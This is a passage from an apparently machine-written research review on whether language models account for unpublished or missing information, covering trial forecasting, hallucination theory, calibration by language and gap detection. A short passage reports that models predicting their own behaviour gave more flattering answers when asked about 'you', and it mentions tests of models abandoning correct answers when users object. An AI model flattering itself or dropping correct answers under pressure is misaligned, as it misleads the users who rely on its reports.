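Businesses also run experiments, and they have their own reasons to publicise the successful ones. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors and compares sales or sign-ups. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) cites figures indicating that only 10 to 20 percent of new versions win, even at companies with long experience of testing. Collections of case studies make wins seem far more common.

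Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells AI evaluations of websites, and used a marketing agency's library of 546 tests to see whether Gemini 3 Flash could pick the winner from screenshots. The new version won 76 percent of the 337 tests with a recorded winner. But when Dooskin recalculated the statistics, 44 percent of the recorded winners came from tests without a significant difference.

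Only 122 of the 546 tests, or 22 percent, were significant wins for the new version, though some of another 31 wins with missing statistics may also have been significant. This rate is much closer to the usual 10 to 20 percent. So in this library, much of the apparent success came from leaving out tests with no recorded winner and counting small leads as wins. Someone training a model on the library could undo that part of the distortion, because the original counts were still available for most tests.

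Dooskin scored the model with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On 330 tests, the model's agreement with the labels, measured by kappa, was 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On the significant tests alone it was 0.11, with an interval that included zero. Dooskin suggests that the model agreed more with the unreliable labels because both it and the agency relied on the same marketing folklore. That is plausible, but the difference between the two figures is small and weakly supported. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did no better on the 159 tests where Dooskin compared the two models.

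Dooskin next let the model abstain by collecting 16 to 20 votes from it on each test and counting only cases with a clear majority. This left about half of the tests and raised kappa on the significant ones to 0.31, but Dooskin had tried several cut-offs on the same data. In a preregistered check on 109 new tests, counting only unanimous votes, the model made 33 calls and got 25 right. The new version had won 31 of those 33 tests, so chance agreement was 78 percent, and the observed 76 percent gave a kappa of −0.10. The sample was too small to refute the earlier result, but it did not support the idea that agreement among the model's votes shows when it is right.

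The model was very consistent, though. It chose the same winner in the new check and an earlier run on all 31 tests where its votes were unanimous both times. Dooskin estimates that a panel of 16 votes contained about as much information as 2 independent votes. Fifteen human experts also agreed with each other fairly well but did no better than chance at predicting the outcomes.

### Newer models and cancer trials

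Lee predicts that models will overestimate how often clinical trials succeed, because they learned from a literature with too many positive results. The closest test so far found the opposite error. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four recent models for the probability that each of 675 Phase 3 (large, late-stage) cancer trials would run to completion, and 75.4 percent of the trials did.

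The table shows each model's average forecast and two measures of forecast quality. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Someone who forecast the completion rate of earlier trials for every trial would have scored 0.193. AUC is the chance that a model gives a completed trial a higher probability of completion than a stopped one, and random guessing scores 0.5.

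| Model | Average forecast (actual rate 75.4%) | Brier score | AUC, 675 trials, enrolment hidden | AUC, 136 later trials, enrolment hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% | 0.101 | 0.899 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 0.129 | 0.844 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.4% | 0.130 | 0.828 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.3% | 0.223 | 0.716 | 0.574 |

All four models were too pessimistic. This doesn't refute Lee's prediction, because a trial that runs to the end counts as completed even if it shows that the drug is useless. Lack of benefit was the stated reason for only about 16 percent of the stopped trials, and more had trouble recruiting patients. The main sample was also selected, since it included only trials with posted results.

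The high scores on the 675 trials partly reflect memory. Given a trial's description without its title, the models returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 43 to 69 percent of the trials. They also recalled too many trials as stopped. Of the trials that Claude recalled as stopped, 30 percent had been completed, and for DeepSeek the figure was 53 percent. News coverage may contribute to this, since a halted trial is more newsworthy than one that finishes on schedule, but Fezzi did not test that.

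The trials in the last column ended after GPT-5.5's training data did, although Claude could have seen some of the outcomes. Every model did worse on these trials. Fezzi compared models with different training dates and found no sign that memory explained Claude's lead over the others, but among the trials that ended after all the stated training dates, only nine had been stopped.

The forecasts were also quite easy to recalibrate. DeepSeek answered 0 or 100 percent for 85 percent of the trials, which made its Brier score worse than the constant forecast's. Fezzi used the known outcomes of half of the trials to adjust the forecasts for the other half, and vice versa. DeepSeek's score improved to 0.148, and every model's average forecast moved to about 75 percent. Like Hobor and colleagues' interval-widening method, the correction needed true outcomes from outside the model.

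### Drug candidates that nobody tested

Publishing every result would still leave out experiments that nobody ran. *Beyond survivorship bias* (Dunn and Beltran, 2026) describes this problem in models that predict whether a drug candidate will be toxic. Chemists discard many compounds early because part of the molecule looks dangerous. The models then learn only from compounds that passed this screen, and their developers test them on the same kind of compound. AI systems that design molecules can now propose the kinds that chemists used to discard.

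Dunn and Beltran distinguish between a model's error on compounds with recorded outcomes, on all compounds chemists proposed in the past, and on compounds it will face in use. Suppose 30 percent of past proposals had a suspicious structure and chemists tested none of them. If a model is wrong about 5 percent of ordinary compounds and 40 percent of suspicious ones, its measured error is 5 percent, but its error over all past proposals would be 15.5 percent. If 60 percent of an AI system's proposals have suspicious structures, the same model's error in use rises to 26 percent, though a new test on the recorded outcomes would still show 5 percent.

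Nobody knows the real value of the 40 percent in this example. Giving more weight to compounds that resemble the missing ones doesn't help if chemists tested none of the relevant kind. This is the same failure of positivity that arises with an English-only filter. The discarded compounds also weren't necessarily toxic. Some of the old rules were overcautious, and chemists dropped other compounds because they were hard to make or too weak.

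Records of why chemists dropped a compound would help a model express the right kind of uncertainty. Two new molecules may be equally unlike anything in the training data, but one may come from an unexplored area and the other from an area that companies repeatedly abandoned after warning signs. An uncertainty estimate based only on chemical similarity would not distinguish between them. Dunn and Beltran recommend tracing these decisions, and then either testing some of the excluded compounds or relying less on the model's predictions about them. They present a framework but do not measure how large the error is in practice.

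### Testing whether publication bias is the cause

Few of these studies can separate the effect of unpublished failures from other causes of error. Lee proposes an experiment that would come closer to doing so. Researchers would take 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, and give several models only what was known when each trial began, such as the drug, disease and design. They would ask the models to estimate each trial's chance of success, then compare the estimates with the outcomes. Lee also suggests showing the models related successes, related failures or both, to see whether examples of success alone make the forecasts worse.

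Fezzi's results show that such an experiment could go wrong because registry records can partly reveal a trial's outcome. For a stopped trial, the registry's enrolment figure is the number of patients who had joined by the time it stopped, and the ratio of actual to planned enrolment alone ranked the trials with an AUC of 0.755. Researchers would have to use each record as it stood at registration and include trials that ended after the models' training. They would also need to define success as the drug meeting its main goal, and find out what happened in trials that never posted results.

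A model might overestimate success in this experiment for reasons unrelated to publishing. Lee therefore suggests comparing the models' errors across medical fields. For each field, researchers would measure how often published papers report success and how often registered trials succeed. If publication bias causes the errors, they should be larger in fields where the two rates differ more.

A correlation across fields between a model's errors and publication bias doesn't by itself show that the model learned the bias from published papers, because both measures subtract the same true success rate. Suppose trials succeed 30, 50 and 70 percent of the time in three fields, and 90 percent of published papers report success in each. The publication bias is then 60, 40 and 20 points. A model that always answers 50 percent is 20 points too high in the first field, correct in the second and 20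 points too low in the third. Its errors correlate perfectly with publication bias, even though its answers don't depend on the published papers.

Researchers could avoid the problem by comparing fields with similar true success rates but different published ones. Suppose half of trials succeed in each of two fields, but 60 percent of published papers report success in one and 95 percent in the other. A model affected by publication bias should give higher forecasts in the second field, while a model that corrected for the selection would give about the same forecast in both. A model might have the information to make this correction, because the published literature also includes overall failure rates. For example, Lee cites a paper reporting that over 90 percent of drug candidates that enter clinical trials never reach approval.

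## Evidence on whether models notice what they have not seen

A model can correct for unpublished trials only if something leads it to consider that trials are missing. Few experiments have tested this, but many have tested how models respond to other kinds of missing information. Some concern gaps in a model's own training data, such as languages that rarely appear in it. Others concern gaps in material a user provides, such as a document with lines removed. The experiments also support different senses of "account for", since a model's internal probabilities may reflect the gap, the model may truthfully report it, or the model may produce a corrected estimate.

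### Estimating what a sample has missed

A random sample contains some information about what it has missed. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out how to use it while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park. Suppose a random sample contains 1,000 mentions of facts, and 200 of them are of facts that appear only once in the sample. The Good–Turing estimate is that about a fifth of further mentions will be of facts that the sample doesn't contain:

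share of new facts in the next draws ≈ number of facts seen exactly once / number of draws

The estimate works because the order of random draws doesn't matter, so a mention removed at random from the sample is just like the next draw after the other 999. Those 999 lack its fact only if the full sample mentioned that fact once, which has a chance of 200 in 1,000. The estimate is accurate for large samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that, with a million draws, the estimate falls within 0.6 percentage points of the true share at least 99 percent of the time.

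The estimate is about further draws from the same process, so it doesn't contradict the argument that a selected sample can't reveal its own selection. Suppose journalists have written 1,000 articles about the 125 documented firms, and 25 of these firms appear in only one article each. The estimate is that 2.5 percent of further articles will be about a firm not yet documented. This could well be right even if 87.5 percent of all firms are missing from the articles, because journalists would go on ignoring mostly the same ones.

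Good–Turing therefore measures how thinly a corpus covers facts under a given selection, and firms that nobody would ever write about have no effect on it. Developers can also distort the measure by removing duplicates, since a fact that appeared on many copies of a page then looks as if it was mentioned once.

### Unseen facts and hallucination

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used the estimate to explain why models state plausible falsehoods. They consider arbitrary facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. They call a model calibrated if it generates each kind of statement with a probability that matches how often that kind occurs in the text. The term usually concerns how often the model's claims are true.

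If a fifth of the mentions are of facts seen once, then about a fifth of new text will state facts that the model hasn't seen. A calibrated model therefore gives about a fifth of its probability to unseen statements. It can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and there are vastly more false ones, so nearly all of that fifth is false. In general,

hallucination rate ≥ share of mentions that are of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

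The small terms shrink as the training set grows and as possible falsehoods outnumber facts by a wider margin. The proof assumes that the documents are independent draws from one distribution and contain no errors. It also needs an assumption about how probable the unseen facts are. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this assumption, one version of the bound becomes vacuous for a large enough corpus.

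Kalai and Vempala don't conclude that hallucination is inevitable. They note that tuning after pretraining can reduce it, though it makes the model somewhat less calibrated. Their result doesn't explain errors about facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the titles of well-known articles.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation on models that predict each word from the one before. They trained the models on 10,000 statements about films and varied how often they repeated facts. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. In some experiments, repeating as little as 5 percent of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40 percent, because it moved probability towards facts the model had seen.

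In a sense, these models account for missing facts in their internal probabilities, since a well-trained one assigns about the right total probability to facts it hasn't seen. But that probability goes to invented facts, and the total is right only for text selected in the same way as the training data. A model trained on the 1,000 articles would assign about 2.5 percent to new firms, and the firms it invented would presumably survive about as often as the documented ones.

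### Whether models know how much they know

*Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models know how much they have read about a particular subject, which is different from reserving probability for unseen facts in general. The study used invented diaries, which no model could have already seen. The diaries covered 1,000 to 64,000 fictitious people, with one to eight entries per person, and each entry was a separate training document. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on the diaries, along with examples of the question "Recall all of Tom's diary entries, in order" and its answer. They then asked the same question about people whose entries the models had seen without a worked answer.

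An answer counted as correct only if it listed every entry with no errors or additions. Small models recalled a seemingly random number of entries. Larger models with enough training data tended to recall the right number, and did no worse on people with eight entries than on people with one. Models did better when all of a person's entries were in a single document, so part of the difficulty was combining information from several documents.

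This is decent evidence that models can represent how much text they have seen about someone, at least well enough to stop at the right point. But the entries were numbered, so a model may have needed to learn only the highest number paired with each name. The researchers also withheld no entries, so the experiment didn't test whether models notice missing ones. If Tom had written ten entries and the researchers had withheld the four embarrassing ones, a model would have earned a perfect score by reciting the other six.

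Models do much worse at listing real sets. In *KnowledgeBerg*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked open models to list all members of each of 1,183 bounded sets, such as the 88 official constellations. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had an F1 score of 37 percent, and several scored below 15 percent. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the models knew their lists were incomplete, which would be more relevant here.

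Zhang, Meng and colleagues also asked multiple-choice questions that require knowing a complete set not mentioned in the question, such as comparing how many constellations belong to different groups. Models' ability to list a set completely had almost no correlation (0.002) with whether they answered such questions correctly. The researchers suggest that models often fail to identify what a question requires, even when they have the knowledge. A question about how often bakeries survive poses the same difficulty, since answering it requires considering all bakeries, including undocumented ones that aren't mentioned in the question.

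### Counts of training text as a warning

Outsiders can predict fairly well where a model's memory will fail. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from broad fields with millions of works to narrow subjects with fewer than 50. They checked the references against catalogues and fitted the formula

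recall quality = σ(α log P + β log S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters in the model and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. For 16 models of known size, P and S together explained 60 percent of the variation in quality. Each tenfold increase in works on a topic raised the quality score by about 0.08 on average. Within the Llama family, each tenfold increase in parameters raised it by about 0.22.

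The study measured recall rather than awareness of gaps. The prompt required ten references and no commentary, so a model that detected it had only three could not indicate this. The count S comes from a catalogue of published works, which is only a rough guide to how often a topic appears in training text. S also can't show selection within a topic. For example, psychology looks well covered by this measure because its literature is enormous, although its journals leave out most null results.

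If a model's uncertainty did not reflect how little its training text covered a topic, counting the relevant text should help a lot in detecting the model's errors. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025), using two RedPajama models whose 1.3 trillion tokens of training text are public. They counted how often phrases from each question and answer occurred in that text, then trained classifiers to separate right answers from wrong ones, using sets in which half the answers were wrong.

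| Question set | Best accuracy using only the model's probability for its answer | Best accuracy with counts added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 77.6% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% | 73.3% |
| CoQA | 71.2% | 72.8% |

The counts added little on two of the three sets. The gain on NQ-Open was larger but uncertain, because accuracy there varied a lot between runs. The fuller classifiers also used the model's probability for the question, so the counts may not account for all of the gains. The model's probability for its answer was the best single predictor of errors.

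Internal probabilities seem to contain most of the information about errors that phrase counts provide. This is moderate evidence that they already reflect how little the corpus covers a subject, though phrase counts are a crude measure of coverage. The test questions all had known answers, so the study provides little evidence about subjects on which nobody wrote.

### Confidence by language and country

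English dominates most training corpora. Several studies have found that models' confidence falls less than their accuracy in other languages, so the models don't fully account for this imbalance. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 11 percent of the answers GPT-4o gave with strong certainty in English were wrong. The rate was higher in every other language tested, reaching 18 percent in Mandarin. Mandarin text is plentiful online, so a shortage of training text is probably not the only cause.

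*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) controlled for difficulty by using the same questions in each language. It studied models that output a probability for each option so that software can act on it, and found that they too were worse calibrated in languages with little text. Adding a little multilingual data to the tuning helped, but how much it could help depended on the base model. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites earlier work in which calibration examples in several languages also reduced the errors, but only partly.

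These results are compatible with models having some awareness of where their training data is thin. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models are most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90 percent in English to 50 percent in Yoruba, while its average confidence falls from 85 to 70 percent. The model is right to be less confident in Yoruba, but it is still 20 points overconfident there. The errors across languages may therefore be one case of a general tendency to adjust confidence too little for difficulty.

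Testing how well a model handles a language is also different from testing what it knows about a place. A chemistry question translated into Yoruba tests how well a model reads Yoruba, while an English question about Nigerian bakeries tests whether its corpus covers Nigeria. There is much less evidence about places. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) had models classify reports of violent events in two countries. Recalibration reduced their error scores by an average of 17 percent for Nigeria and 27 percent for Cameroon, so their original probabilities were apparently worse for Cameroon. But the models were given the reports to read, and the Cameroonian data also had fewer examples of some categories, so the result is only weak evidence of what they had learned about either country.

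A model could be perfectly calibrated in every language and still be misled by how its training data was selected. If foreign newspapers report mostly violence from a country, a model trained on them might answer questions about the reported events with appropriate confidence but greatly overestimate how violent ordinary life there is.

### Free generation and self-description

When a base model writes freely, its output reflects quite accurately the kinds of text it was trained on. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) studied 92 base models released between 2019 and 2024. They gave each model only the marker that begins a document and collected 5,000 to 10,000 pieces of text. A classifier sorted these into categories such as web pages, code, books and academic writing. For models with documented training data, the share of web content in the output had a correlation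 of 0.916 with its share in the training data.

The log-loss argument predicts this, although a high correlation doesn't mean the shares were equal. The method works on base models, and tuned models may no longer generate text in the same proportions.

Free generation measures the corpus distribution, so it can't by itself correct for selection. If a model wrote thousands of stories about firms that tried the risky strategy, about 64 percent of those firms might survive. An investigator who knew the true survival rate from a register could compare the two figures to get the reporting ratio without access to the corpus, but the investigator would then be accounting for selection, not the model.

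Asking a model to describe itself is easier but seems much less informative. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, for example how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. They compared each prediction with what the model did.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
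| --- | --- |
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The same model's prediction about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the items | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the items | 0.35 |

The models seem to have had a general idea of how AI assistants behave but no special knowledge of themselves. The newest models had a better idea of how assistants behave but were no better at identifying their own tendencies. Asking the models about "you" also made their answers more flattering.

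These experiments concern behaviour, and a model might describe its training data more accurately. But if those descriptions are equally generic, a model that says "my training data overrepresent English" is repeating what people write about language models. The statement is still true of most models, because most corpora share sources such as Common Crawl. A generic description can therefore be a true report that selection may matter. It would fail for an unusual corpus, such as one where a developer had repeated trade magazines three times, and users would most need a specific warning in such cases.

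### How people neglect what they don't see

People are a useful baseline for how well models notice missing material. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested participants who knew exactly how the numbers they saw were selected. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding some from the other side only if there were fewer than three.

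Suppose a participant sees 130, guesses "above", and then sees 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130. But each of the two hidden numbers must be 50, 70 or 90, which is 70 on average, so the best estimate is (520 + 140)/6 = 110. Participants had to answer questions about the computer's rule correctly before starting, so they had the information they needed to work this out.

Many participants still averaged the visible numbers. Among those with a stable way of answering, 87 percent made either the full correction or none. A control group that saw "70" in place of each hidden low number did much better, although the 70s gave them no additional information.

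Enke then tested whether people couldn't make the correction or didn't think of it. In one version, the hidden numbers were chosen at random, so there was no selection to correct for, and many participants still ignored them. In another, the visible numbers were harder to average, and neglect increased, even though every hidden number was a 70 for anyone who had guessed "above". A short on-screen reminder about the hidden numbers reduced neglect by about half, so for many people those numbers evidently hadn't come to mind.

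No one seems to have published this experiment with language models, though it would be easy to run. The closest studies test parts of the same skill.

### Colliders and a hurricane survey

To reason correctly about a selected sample, a model has to understand what happens when either of two causes can lead to the same outcome. Suppose half of all firms are profitable and, independently, half have a famous founder. A magazine covers every firm that has at least one of the two. Two-thirds of the covered firms are then profitable, but only half of those with a famous founder are. A famous founder is enough to explain the coverage, so the coverage is no longer evidence that the firm is profitable. Psychologists call this "explaining away", and it underlies the collider bias that McMilin studied.

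In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues gave four language models puzzles of this form that 48 people had already answered. Each puzzle described two independent causes of one effect, and the models and people rated how likely one of the causes was from 0 to 100. When the effect was unknown, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly treated the causes as independent. People and the older GPT-3.5 wrongly treated the causes as tending to occur together.

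The models did less well at explaining away, the kind of inference that reasoning about selection requires. When the effect was present, learning that one cause was also present should have lowered the probability of the other, and learning that it was absent should have raised it. No model fully made both adjustments. These models are now old and had to answer with a single number and no written reasoning, so newer ones may well do better. The puzzles also stated the causal structure, so success would have supported the claim that a model can correct its estimate once someone describes the selection, as with the firms and the ratio of 16.

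Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly on a test in which it had to identify the selection itself. In *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026) studied an online survey of 946 Florida residents after Hurricane Milton in 2024. They asked the model to use the published literature about disasters to rank the groups that such a survey would probably underrepresent. They then compared its ranking with the real gaps between the sample and census figures for eight groups.

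The rank correlation was 0.12, well below the chosen usefulness threshold of 0.5. The model correctly predicted that Hispanic respondents would be underrepresented. But it ranked Black respondents as the most underrepresented group, although their share was within one percentage point of the census figure. It didn't predict that people with high incomes would be underrepresented (10.5 percent of the sample against 15.0 percent of the population), or that people reporting a disability would be heavily overrepresented (29.1 against 14.0 percent).

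With only eight groups, a correlation of 0.12 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so this is weak evidence about models' ability in general. The model's errors came from giving a sensible description of selection in a different kind of survey. The literature on disasters describes people who lose their homes or phone service, while this sample came from an online panel whose members chose to join. The errors illustrate the risk that a model will apply a correction learned in one setting to a sample that doesn't need it.

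Wang and colleagues also had the model fill in answers that they had deleted, mostly from respondents with several disadvantages, such as low income or rented housing. They gave it statistics from 757 complete responses, including how disadvantaged respondents' answers typically differed from everyone else's. Its typical error was 1.44 points on a five-point scale, slightly below the 1.50 of the best standard method. Its average bias was also small, but only because larger errors in opposite directions for different groups offset each other. This does support the third sense, a corrected estimate, but people supplied the information needed for the correction.

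### Documents with lines removed

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, then asked which lines were missing. Comparing the two texts was enough to identify every missing line. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best average F1 score among 14 models was 71 percent, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and no model exceeded 40 percent on the code changes.

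The task was much easier when the researchers inserted lines from elsewhere instead of deleting existing ones. The three models they tested this way found nearly all of the inserted lines in poems. Marking each deletion with a visible placeholder also raised scores, by 35.7 percent on average. Fu and colleagues suggest that attention, the mechanism these models use to look up pieces of the text, has nothing to look up where text is missing.

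Newer models probably do better, and a short computer program could solve the task perfectly. The effect of the placeholders is the most relevant finding because some omissions from a corpus leave a similar mark, though most leave none. Examples of such marks are an unanswered forum question and a registered trial with no published result.

### Uncertainty as information disappears

When some of the relevant text is missing, a good estimator should become less certain. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) took this criterion from multiple imputation, a statistical method that fills each gap several times and measures uncertainty by how much the results differ. He asked GPT-4o mini questions about short passages, which he cut to various lengths or removed entirely. He asked each question ten times and measured confidence, the share of the ten responses that gave the most common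 answer, and entropy, how widely the answers were spread.

Sets of answers with the same confidence can have very different entropy. If five of ten answers agree and the other five agree on something else, confidence is 0.5 and entropy is 0.69. If the other five are all different, confidence is still 0.5 but entropy is 1.50. As van Buuren removed text, entropy rose, while confidence fell too slowly. On 148 questions that depended strongly on the passage, accuracy without the passage was 5 percent, but confidence was still 52 percent.

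That contrast partly results from how he chose the questions. He kept only those for which removing the passage greatly lowered accuracy and spread out the answers. The pattern was the same in the full sample of 400, but entropy predicted accuracy only slightly better than confidence did.

Both measures failed on about 10 percent of the 400 questions, where the model without the passage gave a consistent wrong answer with almost no spread. For example, when asked what "AFC" stands for in a passage about American football, the model answered correctly with the passage but consistently gave the name of the Asian football body without it. Ensembles that share a bias fail in the same way, and selection in training data tends to produce this kind of error. Entropy is therefore some evidence that a model's internal probabilities respond to missing information, but only when the model does not strongly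 favor a wrong answer.

### Questions that the material only partly covers

Models can also report a gap in words if told to. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two models reference material and three-part questions. For example, a student might ask whether a foreign degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether an average of 70 percent is enough. The material often covered only one or two of the parts and was meant to tempt the models into unsupported conclusions about the rest.

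With no further instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim about 71 percent of the parts that the material didn't cover, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B about 90 percent. When Mohammadi added a sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say which parts it didn't cover, the rates fell to 0 and 6 percent. Llama also began to withhold 7 percent of the answers the material contained. A stricter judge model found more unsupported claims, but the change was about as large, from 85 to 2 percent for Claude.

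This was a pilot with 30 cases, written by one person. A claim could count as unsupported even if it was true, so the high initial rates don't mean that the models were usually wrong. Using their own knowledge may also have been reasonable when they had no instruction not to.

Even with the instruction, the models often made claims stronger than those in the material. For example, they restated "Most programmes require 6.5" as a flat requirement of 6.5. The stricter judge found an added claim, often of this sort, in 17 to 19 percent of the covered parts. This error is worrying for anyone interested in base rates, because words like "most" and "many" are often the only information about frequency in a text.

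Enke's reminder, which halved neglect, only reminded people about the hidden numbers, whereas Mohammadi's added sentence also told the models what to do about the gaps. The drop may therefore be due to the models following that instruction as much as to their noticing the gaps. The result clearly supports the second sense of accounting for missing information, a truthful report, but it does not test for a corrected estimate.

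The gaps were also easy to find, because each question listed its parts and a model could check each part against the material. But if someone gives a model the 125 accounts and asks how often such firms survive, the question lists nothing that is visibly missing from the accounts.
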